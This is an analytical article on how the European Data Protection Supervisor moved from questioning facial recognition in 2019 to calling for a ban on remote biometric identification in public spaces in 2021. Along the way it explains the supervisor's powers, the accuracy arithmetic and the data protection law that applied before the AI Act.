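# The European Data Protection Supervisor on facial recognition and remote biometric identification

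## The supervisor, the technology and the law that already applied

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the institutions and agencies of the European Union handle personal data, and advises EU lawmakers on proposals that affect such data. The name refers to both the office and the person who heads it. Remote biometric identification (RBI) means finding out who someone is, usually from a distance and without their taking part, by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. The EDPS questioned facial recognition in public spaces in 2019, backed a moratorium in 2020 and called for a general ban in 2021. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, restricted RBI but did not ban it entirely.

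### What the EDPS can and cannot do

The EDPS dates from 2004 and now works under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the data protection law for the EU's own institutions. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, it handles complaints, conducts investigations, imposes sanctions on bodies that break the rules and cooperates with national authorities. The AI Act later made it responsible for supervising the AI systems that those institutions use.

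Article 58 of the Regulation, which the EDPS (2019) has published as a separate extract, lists the EDPS's powers. Under its investigative powers, the EDPS can demand information, carry out audits and enter premises. Under its corrective powers, it can reprimand an EU body, order the body to erase data, fine it, or impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Its advisory powers allow it to issue opinions on any data protection matter to the institutions and the public, on request or on its own initiative.

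Article 42 requires the European Commission to consult the EDPS on legislative proposals that affect data protection, as the EDPS reminded lawmakers in guidance of May 2025. For proposals of particular importance, the Commission may also consult the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities and the EDPS. The EDPB and the EDPS then work towards a joint opinion. These opinions are not binding, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can adopt legislation that contradicts them.

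The EDPS could itself ban an EU agency from running a face recognition system, but it has no such power over a city police force or a supermarket chain. Those answer to national supervisory authorities, which each country sets up under its own law, according to EU Monitor. Euronews' *Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman* points out that the EDPS also cannot fine technology companies. When the EDPS called for a ban on RBI in public spaces, it was asking legislators for a ban it had no power to impose.

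Lawmakers can undo the effect of a binding EDPS order by changing the law. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to categorise or delete large stores of personal data that it had kept without establishing which categories of people the data concerned. Within months the Parliament and the Council amended Europol's founding law to let the agency continue processing data it already held, under certain conditions. The EDPS sued and lost at first instance in 2023. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), one reason was that an administrative decision cannot affect legislative acts.

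The appeal, which CDE Universitat de València (2026) lists as case C-698/23 P, failed on 17 November 2026. According to Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the judges held that the EDPS is not a "constitutional body" and so has a limited mandate. Unlike the EU institutions proper, it must show that a law directly concerns its own legal position, and it had not done so. The ruling left open whether the Europol amendment was lawful, as Alexandersson (2026), a critic of the judgment, also stresses in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*. The EDPS may still intervene in cases that others bring, but the same test would presumably hinder any challenge it brought to a facial recognition law that it thought too permissive.

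In October 2019, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, a former head of Poland's data protection authority, wrote a blog post questioning facial recognition. The Parliament and the Council appointed him Supervisor by a joint decision of 5 December 2019, for a five-year term that began the next day.

Wiewiórowski is still in office two years after his term ended because the Parliament and the Council could not agree on a successor. The European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog* reports that the civil liberties committee ranked him third of four candidates, with 26 votes to Bruno Gencarelli's 32. Eunews reported that the member states' ambassadors preferred Wiewiórowski. The choice was still pending in January 2026, when a senior EDPS official quoted by Newman (2026), in *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*, said it mattered for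 the EDPS's "stability and authority". The EDPS website still listed Wiewiórowski as Supervisor on 3 December 2026.

### How face recognition works

*Facial recognition technology*, a 2019 paper from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), explains to legal readers the four steps that face recognition software follows. First the software detects that an image contains a face, much as a phone camera does when it draws a rectangle around one. It then measures the features of that face and turns them into a template, a mathematical representation that keeps only what the comparison needs. Next it compares the template with another and scores how likely they are to come from the same person. Finally, it reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

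Someone has to choose that threshold. A high threshold produces fewer false alarms (false positives) but misses more people the system should have found (false negatives), and a low threshold does the reverse. A single "accuracy" figure for a face recognition system therefore means little, and testers usually report the miss rate at a stated false positive rate.

The type of comparison a system makes matters more for the law than any of this. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. At an automated border gate, a traveller presents a passport, a camera takes a live picture, and the software compares that picture with the image in the passport. The traveller knows about the check and takes part in it, and no central database is necessary because the reference image can be stored in the passport.

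Identification is a one-to-many search. The software compares one template with every template in a database to find out whether the person is in it and, if so, who they are. With a police watchlist, the operator does not know in advance whether a passer-by is on the list, and nearly everyone who walks past is not. Specialists call this open-set identification. FRA separates both tasks from categorisation, in which software estimates a person's sex, age or ethnic origin from the face without trying to identify them.

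Remote biometric identification (RBI) identifies people at a distance, either in real time or retrospectively. In real-time RBI, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, so officers can stop a person who is still in the street. Retrospective RBI, which the AI Act calls "post" remote biometric identification, works on recorded material after the event. It can be milder, as when an investigator takes one suspect's face from a robbery video and searches for it among police photographs. But the same software can also search weeks of footage from a whole district and reconstruct where a person went and whom they met, so delay alone does not determine how many people a search affects.

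Images from street cameras are also worse than passport photographs. Light, distance and the angle of the head limit what the software can measure, so FRA expects live systems to produce more false matches than systems that use pictures taken at a police station or border post.

### What better accuracy changes

Even with a low error rate, a facial recognition system can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical deployment, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of those on the list, it gives 9 true alerts. If it also raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the other 99,990 people, it gives about 100 false alerts. An officer who responds to an alert then has roughly one chance in twelve of stopping the right person.

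| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | about 47% | 100,000 |
| 0.0003% | 9 | fewer than 1 | about 97% | 100,000 |

FRA used the rate in the top row in 2019 to make the same point. The rate in the bottom row is close to what police now report. London's Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces that its live cameras scanned in the year to September 2025, or about 0.0003%. That figure does not include wanted people who walked past unrecognised. Nobody knows how many did, which FRA gives as one reason why accuracy is hard to assess in live use. The table also keeps the hit rate at 90% in every row, which assumes that better software lowers the false alert rate.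 An operator who lowered it only by raising the threshold would lose some of the 9 true alerts.

A system can also have a low overall error rate while making most of its errors on one group. FRA reported higher error rates for women and people of colour, and noted that testers rarely consider people with disabilities.

Still, the objection that these systems make errors has become weaker since 2019, and a case against RBI that rests mainly on false matches has to account for the bottom row. The last column is the same in every row because finding 9 people requires the system to create and compare a template for everyone who passes, and this would be true even of a perfect system. If the scanning itself is a wrong, better engineering cannot fix it. Whether it is a wrong, and of what kind, is a legal question.

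### The law before the AI Act

Before the AI Act, no EU statute set specific rules for facial recognition in public spaces. General data protection law applied, and the relevant statute depended on who ran the system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers police and prosecutors in the member states. Regulation 2018/1725, the only one of the three that the EDPS enforces, covers the EU's own institutions.

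All three share one definition, which in the GDPR is Article 4(14). Biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. An ordinary photograph of a crowd meets this definition only once software processes the faces by technical means that allow identification, which in practice happens at the template step.

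By the reasoning of a 2019 High Court ruling in Cardiff, the strict rules also protect the 99,990 people who are on no list. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case against South Wales Police. The court found that the system could not rule out a passer-by without first processing their biometric data. It rejected the argument that the police identify only the people they are looking for because they discard the other templates within a second. On this reading, the last column of the table counts people whose sensitive data the police have processed.

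Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits the processing of biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a person. Article 9(2) lists ten exemptions, and the two most relevant here are explicit consent and substantial public interest. Explicit consent hardly works in a public square, because walking past a sign does not count as consent and a person who refuses would have to stay away. Substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection and provides specific safeguards. The Danish data protection authority relied on this exemption in 2019 when it approved a football club's plan to recognise banned supporters at its stadium.

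The police are subject to a different rule, Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which does not open with a prohibition. It allows the processing of biometric data "only where strictly necessary", with appropriate safeguards, and only in one of three situations: EU or national law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. A national parliament can meet the first condition itself by passing a law that authorises its police to use face recognition, so the main limit is that the processing must be "strictly necessary".

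The strict necessity test does constrain the police to some extent. In January 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a Bulgarian case, that police may not systematically collect the biometric and genetic data of everyone formally accused of an intentional offence without checking whether each collection is strictly necessary. But authorities could also interpret the test permissively. FRA reports that in October 2019 the Swedish data protection authority allowed the police to compare faces from camera footage with a list of more than 40,000 pictures.

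The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above all these statutes and protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52(1), any limit on such rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of others. A court tests necessity by asking whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim, and proportionality by weighing what the measure achieves against the harm to the people affected. Article 25 of Regulation 2018/1725 repeats much of this test for the EU institutions.

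The rule on essence, by contrast, involves no weighing. If a measure destroys the core of a right, it is unlawful however many criminals it would catch. The Court of Justice has seldom found that a measure does this. It did so in 2015, in the first case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought over data transfers to the United States, where it held that laws giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromise the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, it had struck down the EU's rules on the blanket storage of telephone and internet records as disproportionate, but found that they left the essence of that right intact because the records did not reveal what people had said.

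Scanning every face in a square could fall on either side of that line. It can take away a person's ability to go about in public without the authorities knowing who they are, even though the camera captures no conversation. If that ability belongs to the essence of private life, no safeguards can make the practice lawful, and a ban follows. Otherwise, the lawfulness of each deployment depends on its purpose, its duration, the size of its watchlist and the alternatives, and a legislator may reasonably set conditions instead.

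## From a question to a moratorium, 2019 to 2020

The EDPS's position on facial recognition in public spaces began with a blog post, Wiewiórowski's *Facial recognition* (2019), published on the EDPS website on 28 October 2019 with the subtitle "A solution in search of a problem?" Wiewiórowski was then Assistant Supervisor, as the EDPS's *Newsletter (74)* shows, and Giovanni Buttarelli, the Supervisor, had died that summer. That autumn, more than 100 organisations and several hundred experts urged data protection officials to adopt a moratorium, according to *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC.

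### The arguments of the blog post

Wiewiórowski was concerned about identification and had little objection to verification at borders. He attributed the spread of facial recognition to security and convenience. On security, he thought politicians were responding to a popular fear that associates foreigners crossing borders with crime and terrorism. He noted that the Chinese government cited terrorism to justify its surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. On convenience, he pointed to the wish to enter a building or use a service without producing a document. He did not list profit as a cause, although FRA reported a month later that businesses widely used the technology to profile customers and predict their preferences.

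Five legal points followed. The least contentious was that the GDPR's rules on biometric data already cover facial recognition. (He cited the definition of such data as Article 2(14) instead of 4(14), and left out its words about specific technical processing.)

The necessity argument is stronger. The more seriously a measure interferes with a fundamental right, the harder it is to meet the Charter's necessity test. Wiewiórowski asked whether there was any evidence yet that anyone needed the technology, and whether less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. He wrote that efficiency and convenience could not be enough, and if he is right, security is the only reason left to scan a public space.

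He ruled out consent as a legal basis for facial recognition in public spaces, but conceded that EU and national legislators have discretion to decide where the technology is proportionate and necessary. His argument about consent therefore mainly affects a shop or stadium that no statute authorises to use the technology, and has little effect on a police force whose parliament has passed such a statute.

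On accountability, he complained that operators had deployed the technology without being open about it. People did not know who held their data, for how long or who else received it, and developers had fed their systems with pictures from the internet and social media without asking permission. Disclosure duties and audits could fix much of this, so his complaint supports regulation more than prohibition.

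Wiewiórowski's last legal point tied accuracy to data minimisation, the rule that an operator may process only the data it needs. He wrote that pursuing accuracy leads to endless collection of sensitive data, and that there will never be enough data to eliminate bias or the risk of false matches. He is literally right about errors, since any match threshold produces some, but courts still hear eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. Accuracy was also improving. FRA's *The case of facial recognition technology* (2020), a presentation to a police congress in Berlin, noted an "enormous increase in accuracy". In June 2020 the EDPS (2020) itself wrote, in Opinion 4/2020, that bias in AI "can and must be measured and corrected". The two statements are compatible, since a bias can be corrected without being eliminated, but the later one treats bias as a fault for engineers to fix. The point about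 data minimisation is stronger, because developers who want fewer errors on under-represented groups need to collect more images of faces from those groups.

Wiewiórowski thought it was a mistake to consider only privacy. He argued that a person's face is part of her identity, and that she is free to change it or hide it. When companies and governments turn it into an object for automated measurement, they affect her dignity, even if no authoritarian state ever gets hold of the system. This argument would apply even if the technology were perfectly accurate and well governed. One difficulty is that passport gates also measure faces, and he had called that use seemingly unobjectionable. The difference is presumably that the traveller knows about the check and takes part in it.

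He added that authorities and companies tend to test the technology on the poorest and most vulnerable, on ethnic minorities, migrants and children. He gave little evidence for this, although one of his examples, a Swedish school fined for tracking attendance with facial recognition, fits the claim about children. He also expected a chilling effect on expression and association. In Hong Kong, protesters had worn masks to evade facial recognition, and the government had then banned masks.

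Wiewiórowski's weakest claim, made in the title and repeated near the end, is that facial recognition is a solution to a problem that "does not exist". Banned football supporters do try to get back into stadiums, which is why the Danish club wanted to recognise them. Busch, Czajka and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstandings in Misunderstandings on Biometrics*, a position paper for the European Association for Biometrics (EAB), point to the investigations of the terrorist attacks at Brussels airport and on Berlin's Breitscheidplatz, where it helped that cameras can capture a face without the person's cooperation. Those searches followed known crimes, so they do not show that anyone needs to scan crowds live. The problems are still real, and Wiewiórowski makes his point better when he asks whether facial recognition is necessary.

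He reported that a number of jurisdictions had moved to impose moratoria, but did not call for a ban himself. He asked the EU to determine whether, "if ever", a democratic society can permit the technology, and said lawmakers should turn to safeguards only if the answer was yes. *Facial recognition* (2020), a panel talk by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, made the same point about the order of the questions, arguing that a debate about regulation and efficiency can distract from whether people accept being "walking barcodes" at all.

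### The Commission's draft ban

The Commission was meanwhile preparing a White Paper on AI, a policy document that sets out options before legislation. A draft from December 2019 reached the press in January. It suggested a "time-limited ban" on facial recognition in public spaces, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission Unveils Bold European Approach to AI Regulation* (2020). The ban would have lasted three to five years, while the EU worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks.

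Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* reported that the proposed ban covered public and private users and could have disrupted Germany's plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports. But Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* reported possible exceptions for security projects, which might have allowed the German plan if read broadly.

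In the same draft, the Commission warned that a ban might hamper the technology's development and said it preferred to concentrate on fully applying the GDPR. It had dropped the ban from the text by 21 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) links the change to stakeholders' objections after the leak.

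Three days later Wiewiórowski, by now Supervisor, moved in the opposite direction in a speech closing a data protection conference in Brussels, published as Wiewiórowski (2020), in *CPDP 2020*. He said that several data protection authorities, "including my own", now echoed calls for a moratorium or even an outright ban on facial recognition in public places. He suggested that automated recognition in public, whether by face, gait or fingerprints, might be a good place to start prohibiting harmful practices. The Commission consulted the EDPS on the draft White Paper on 29 January, eight days after the date of the version without the ban.

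In mid-February Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital affairs, told reporters that the GDPR in effect said "don't use it", because operators cannot get consent. The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020) took this to mean that the technology was unlawful. But consent is only one of the exemptions, and the White Paper of 19 February pointed to public interest as another. AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* notes that the Commission now saw no need for a moratorium and would accept remote biometric identification where there was "substantial public interest".

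The Commission did class RBI as high-risk in every sector and promised a broad European debate on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify its use. That sounds similar to Wiewiórowski's "if ever", but deployment could continue during the debate. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quotes Diego Naranjo of the campaign network European Digital Rights, who objected that the EU should prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technologies whose effects it did not fully understand.

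The EDPS's public reaction that month was mild. In a blog post of 21 February, which DataGuidance's *EU* summarises, Wiewiórowski wrote that using facial recognition to identify someone in a public place is significantly more intrusive than using it to unlock a phone. He also wanted agreement on how to apply GDPR principles such as data minimisation to AI. The summary mentions no call for a moratorium.

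### Opinion 4/2020

The EDPS answered formally on 29 June 2020 in Opinion 4/2020, its contribution to the public consultation on the White Paper. In paragraph 13, it wrote that applications such as live facial recognition interfere with fundamental rights so deeply that they "may call into question the essence" of those rights. If the EDPS had left out the word "may", it would have been logical to request a permanent ban rather than a moratorium.

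The EDPS relied instead on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a grave risk before they can estimate how likely it is. Precaution does not automatically lead to a moratorium either, and in a footnote the EDPS listed licensing, monitoring and stricter standards among the other forms it can take.

In its specific case against RBI, which begins at paragraph 62, the EDPS found two separate problems with identifying people and processing their biometric data. Each can happen at a distance, on a large scale and sometimes covertly, and either may justify restrictions without the other. Software that infers emotions from faces, for example, processes bodily data without identifying anyone. Operators can also hide RBI easily, and they often present it as an "experiment". Such experiments could grow into pervasive surveillance.

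Such growth can happen through function creep, since an operator can easily use cameras and software already in place for other purposes. The EDPS gave examples from the pandemic, when some people proposed using RBI systems, or parts of them, to measure social distancing, check whether people wore masks, or take temperatures with cameras that contain thermometers. The EDPS warned that some of these uses might fall outside the GDPR but could still have a chilling effect.

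Another EDPS paper raised the same concern, and Busch and colleagues replied that function creep is already unlawful. They cited Article 13(3) of the GDPR, but it only requires operators to inform people before using their data for a new purpose. The principle of purpose limitation, which bars incompatible new uses, would have supported their argument better.

Even that principle does not stop a legislator from authorising new uses, much as the Parliament and the Council did for the data that Europol already held. This happened more slowly with the EU's border and migration databases. The EU developed them independently of one another, as Wiewiórowski (2020) pointed out in *The State of Biometrics*, and a later law required a shared service for searching fingerprints and faces across them.

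In paragraph 66 the EDPS supported "the idea of a moratorium" on deploying automated recognition of human features in public spaces in the EU. The features were faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and "other biometric or behavioural signals". The wording makes no exception for private companies or retrospective searches. The Commission's leaked draft had covered only facial recognition, and its ban would have lasted at most five years.

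The EDPS set two conditions for ending the moratorium instead of a date. An informed and democratic debate had to take place, and the EU and its member states had to have all appropriate safeguards, including a comprehensive legal framework to guarantee proportionality "for the specific use case". The first condition is hard to apply because nobody can certify that a debate has been informed enough. Legislators can meet the second by passing a sufficiently careful law, and the reference to specific use cases implies that some uses would be proportionate.

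Elsewhere in the Opinion, the EDPS argued that extra rules for AI that processes personal data appeared unnecessary, because the GDPR already adjusts its duties to the level of risk. For RBI, the EDPS evidently thought the GDPR was not enough. It also asked whether people wanted the technology, and cited a FRA study in which over 80% of Europeans opposed sharing their facial data with authorities. This finding is suggestive, though sharing data with an authority differs from walking past a camera.

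Paragraph 67 confirms that the position was still conditional. It sets strict terms that public authorities could in principle meet to use RBI in a national emergency, such as a health crisis. The EDPS required a basis in EU or national law, reasons of substantial public interest, transparency, proportionality, specific safeguards, a clear time limit, and respect for human dignity and the essence of fundamental rights. It did not explain whether authorities could rely on this paragraph while the moratorium lasted. The paragraph is also hard to reconcile with the warning about function creep, in which the health crisis was the occasion for putting the cameras to new uses.

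### The exchange with the biometrics specialists

Also in June 2020, the EDPS and the Spanish data protection authority published a paper for the general public on 14 misunderstandings about biometrics. These include the beliefs that biometric systems are accurate, that they can always tell two people apart and that nobody can circumvent them. The EAB, which brings together industry, public bodies, NGOs and researchers, replied in August.

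Busch and colleagues accepted several of the corrections, agreeing that light and pose affect the captured image, that face recognition struggles with identical twins, and that anyone can capture a face from a distance without consent. They also found it contradictory that the GDPR does not treat ordinary photographs as biometric data. Their main complaint was that the paper left out the remedies. Error rates had fallen significantly since 2014 in tests by the US standards institute NIST, even in large-scale identification, and border gates could now detect a person holding a printed photograph up to the camera.

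They pressed hardest for template protection. A person cannot replace a stolen face as she would a password, and researchers have reconstructed face images from unprotected templates. A protected system stores only a transformed version of the template. If the method works, a thief cannot recover the face from it, nobody can link it to the same person's record in another database, and the operator can cancel it and issue a new one. An international standard for template protection, ISO/IEC 24745, has existed since 2011. In the same year the EDPS gave a favourable opinion on TURBINE, an EU research project that developed such a method.

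Wiewiórowski discussed the subject in a speech on 7 October 2020 to the Biometrics Institute, a body that promotes responsible use of biometrics. He welcomed the standard and praised TURBINE and two other projects that the EAB had named, but he was unsure how far developers followed the standard, which was by then nine years old. In 2019 security researchers had found an unprotected and mostly unencrypted database of 28 million records, including fingerprints and facial recognition data. It belonged to Biostar 2, a product of the security company Suprema.

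One breach does not show how common such neglect is. But template protection is largely irrelevant to RBI. It guards against thieves and the linking of databases, but it does not stop the police force or shop that runs a watchlist from identifying people, which is the system's purpose.

In the same speech Wiewiórowski argued that accuracy, necessity and proportionality, which his blog post had combined, are separate topics. He said nobody should use a system they do not need, even a perfect one. His example was a Spanish supermarket chain that had installed facial recognition in 40 shops and scanned every customer to find the few whom courts had banned. The Spanish authority had opened an investigation in July. The shops plainly have a problem, and the dispute is over whether they need to scan everyone to solve it. The EDPS had already applied the same test to EU institutions that wanted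 to record staff working hours with biometrics. It found the practice disproportionate because magnetic badges or attendance sheets would be enough.

He then repeated his support for a moratorium, and Biometric Update covered the speech under the headline *EU Data Protection Supervisor backs moratorium on biometrics deployments*. This time he said the moratorium's purpose was to allow a democratic debate, and he did not repeat the condition about safeguards. He also argued that facial recognition in public has the same chilling effect whether or not it is everywhere, because the fear of surveillance is enough to change how people behave. If so, the legal framework the EDPS had asked for in June might not help much, since a passer-by who sees a camera cannot tell which rules its operator follows.

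## From a moratorium to a ban, 2021 to 2023

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would prohibit a few AI practices and attach conditions to others classed as high-risk. The proposal prohibited real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions, and classed all other RBI as high-risk.

### What the Commission proposed

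Police could still use real-time RBI where it was "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a terrorist attack, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- to find or prosecute the perpetrator or suspect of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years.

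The list has 32 categories of offence, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, but also fraud, product piracy and helping someone to enter a country illegally.

A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance, after weighing the harm the police hoped to prevent against the consequences for everyone affected. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the persons covered. In urgent cases the police could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use. The exceptions were available to police only in member states that chose to pass a law allowing them.

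Many uses of RBI fell outside the ban. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), slides that the Commission presented to a Council working party, gives two examples. Police could search selected footage of a past incident for offenders, as they did after the G20 summit in Hamburg. A private operator could scan faces live, as the Danish football club Brøndby did outside its stadium. The ban also did not cover online spaces, the sale of RBI systems, or their use by public authorities for purposes other than law enforcement.

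Even so, the proposal would have tightened the law for police. Under Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a national parliament could authorise face recognition for any police purpose for which it was strictly necessary. For live RBI in public, the proposal replaced that rule with a closed list of three purposes. Private operators remained subject to the GDPR's general prohibition, and Gross lists this difference between the existing rules for police and private operators as part of the ban's rationale.

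### Why a moratorium no longer served

The EDPS responded on 23 April with a statement, quoted by GRC World Forums, regretting that the Commission had not addressed its "earlier calls for a moratorium". It promised to keep advocating a stricter approach to automated recognition in public, whether for commercial, administrative or law enforcement purposes, because remote biometric identification presented "extremely high risks of deep and non-democratic intrusion" into private life.

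Reports differed on what the EDPS was now asking for. GRC World Forums reported that it had requested a temporary ban. Pingen (2021), in *EDPS Comments on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, wrote that the EDPS had stressed the importance of a ban. Wiggin likewise reported, in the headline of *European Data Protection Supervisor welcomes European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act*, that a ban was necessary.

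*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), issued on 18 June, called for a general ban. Its section on prohibited uses does not explain why a moratorium was no longer enough, but the timing suggests that the reason was the legal framework the Commission had put before lawmakers. The EDPS had wanted the moratorium to last until the EU had held a debate and adopted a comprehensive framework. Adopting the Commission's proposal would arguably have met that condition, even if the new law permitted the scanning that the EDPS wanted to stop. To prevent that, the EDPS had to say what the permanent rules should be.

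The ban also had wider backing than the 2020 moratorium, since the national data protection authorities sit on the EDPB. Their backing is a little surprising, because the Danish and Swedish authorities had each approved a use of face recognition in 2019 that such a ban would probably have stopped.

### The arguments of the Joint Opinion

The two bodies thought the Commission had qualified its prohibitions so heavily that they might turn out to be "meaningless in practice". Their first argument against RBI is that an operator may process the data of a vast number of people, such as passengers in airports and train stations, to identify only a few. This is true of any live search, but a proportionality argument also has to consider what the search achieves. Someone who thinks a one-second comparison hardly harms a passer-by may tolerate a great many of them.

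The two bodies also wrote that nobody had yet solved the problem of properly informing people about RBI, which is "frictionless", meaning that people pass the camera without doing anything. A sign at a station entrance informs commuters but gives them no other way to reach the train. They also cannot exercise their rights in time. If the system deletes a template within a second, the person has nothing to inspect or correct, although the quick deletion also protects her.

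The two bodies gave most weight to anonymity. They wrote that RBI has an "irreversible, severe effect" on people's reasonable expectation of being anonymous in public, and so discourages them from speaking, assembling, associating and moving freely. In the press release *EDPB EDPS call for ban on use of AI for automated recognition* (2021), EDPB chair Andrea Jelinek and Wiewiórowski said that RBI meant "the end of anonymity" in public places.

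The Commission had already conceded much of this in its proposal, which acknowledged that live RBI may create a feeling of constant surveillance and dissuade people from assembling. The two sides disagreed over whether limits on time and place can contain the effect. They can if people fear only the cameras they know are scanning, but not if the fear of surveillance alone changes how people behave, as Wiewiórowski had argued in 2020. Neither side cited evidence on this.

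Better software does not weaken the two bodies' case for a ban, because that case did not rest on errors. The Commission did cite biased results as a reason to class RBI as high-risk and to require two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Ni Loideain (2021), in a legal analysis of the proposal, also counted equality among the rights that police biometrics affect.

They also stopped short of saying that RBI destroys the essence of a right, which would have made a proportionality test unnecessary. They did say that software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime touches the essence of human dignity. A ban on RBI that rests on proportionality instead requires showing that no deployment could pass the test, or that a rule with exceptions would fail in practice.

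In paragraph 31, the two bodies criticised the limits of the Commission's ban, including its restriction to real-time systems. They objected that the proposal did not say how long a "significant delay" was, and that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people within hours. They added that identifying the participants in a political protest afterwards would also deter people from protesting. Gross defended the distinction by arguing that live matches have an immediate impact and leave little opportunity for checks. That is a fair reason for treating live matches with more caution, but it does not address a protester's fear that the police will learn she was there. The Hamburg search, Gross's own example of what the ban left out, also followed a summit that drew large protests.

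The two bodies also objected that the ban covered only law enforcement, arguing that RBI for private security poses the same threats to private life and data protection. They were right about the scanning, which is the same whoever owns the camera, but the consequences differ because a shop can turn a customer away but cannot imprison her. The GDPR's general prohibition also gives some protection already, though the Brøndby case shows that operators can get past it.

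Their last objection was that the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify using RBI continuously. Police in a large city are always looking for someone suspected of one of the 32 listed offences, so authorised searches could follow one another without a break. The two bodies also pointed out that the police owe data protection duties to everyone they monitor, not only to suspects.

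### The case for exceptions

Gross illustrated each exception with a case. In the first, someone has kidnapped a child, and the police use live RBI to find the child quickly. In the second, there are credible indications of a terrorist attack at a football match, and the police switch on RBI at strategic places some hours beforehand to stop the attackers before they enter the stadium. In the third, a wanted murderer is on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, and the police use RBI at the station for a limited period.

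The kidnapping is the hardest case for the EDPS. The watchlist might contain only the faces of the child and the kidnapper, and a search of recorded footage might come too late. A judge has confirmed that the live search is necessary, and the system discards everyone else's templates. It is difficult to see why a court weighing a child's life against a second's processing of many travellers' faces should always decide in favour of the travellers.

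Member states had broader objections. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a note from its Presidency to ministers, asked how proportionate it was to ban police from using live RBI when others could use it under the GDPR's exemptions. It warned that even the exceptions might not work in police operations, and observed that criminals "do not follow any type of restrictions". The point about unequal treatment is a good one. It would be odd if a football club could scan a crowd for banned supporters while the police outside could not scan it for a pickpocket. But the EDPB and the EDPS had noticed the same inconsistency and wanted to ban both uses, so the inconsistency alone does not settle whether to allow both or ban both.

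The argument about continuous use is a good reply to the exception for suspects. Even in Gross's example, the police could extend the search from the station to other public spaces where the murderer was likely to be. The argument does not work against the kidnapping or the football match, because such events are rare and the police would have to point to a specific victim or threat. The Joint Opinion dismisses the conditions on authorisation, time and place in half a sentence, without explaining why judges would fail to enforce them.

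A better reply is that police can find a child within hours only if the city already has suitable cameras, software and trained staff in many of the places where the child might appear. Lawmakers would be approving a permanent system for rare events, and the EDPS had warned in 2020 that operators can easily put such systems to new uses. Xabier Lareo, an EDPS official, came close to this argument when he said that even the limited exemptions "still imply mass surveillance", at an event covered in Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*.

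This reply depends on a prediction about how governments behave. The Joint Opinion also does not discuss the risk that, under a total ban, the police would fail to find a child whom they could have found with live RBI. The size of that risk is unclear, because Gross's cases are hypothetical and his slides cite no case in which live RBI had found a kidnapped child. The Council's note said it was essential to establish that the exceptions matched "realistic situations".

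### The scope of the ban

The two bodies wanted to prohibit "any use of AI" to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". They listed the same features as the EDPS had in 2020, from faces and gait to keystrokes. The ban would have covered both live and retrospective searches by police, other authorities and companies. It also seems to have ruled out the emergency uses that the EDPS had been prepared to accept a year earlier, although the Joint Opinion does not mention them.

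For consistency, they also asked for a ban on large-scale remote identification in online spaces, which would presumably cover a service that matches a stranger's photograph with faces collected from social media. They could not see how "this type of practice" would meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality. The phrase comes right after the sentence about online spaces, so it may not cover streets and stations. If it does, they thought existing law already prohibited RBI there, and the ban would mainly have spared people from having to challenge each deployment in court.

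Two related bans would have applied beyond public spaces. One would have stopped authorities and companies from using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the Charter prohibits discrimination. The other would have prohibited AI that infers emotions, except for well-specified health or research purposes. A ban on identification alone would not have covered either practice. For most of these systems, the Commission had proposed only a duty to inform the people exposed to them.

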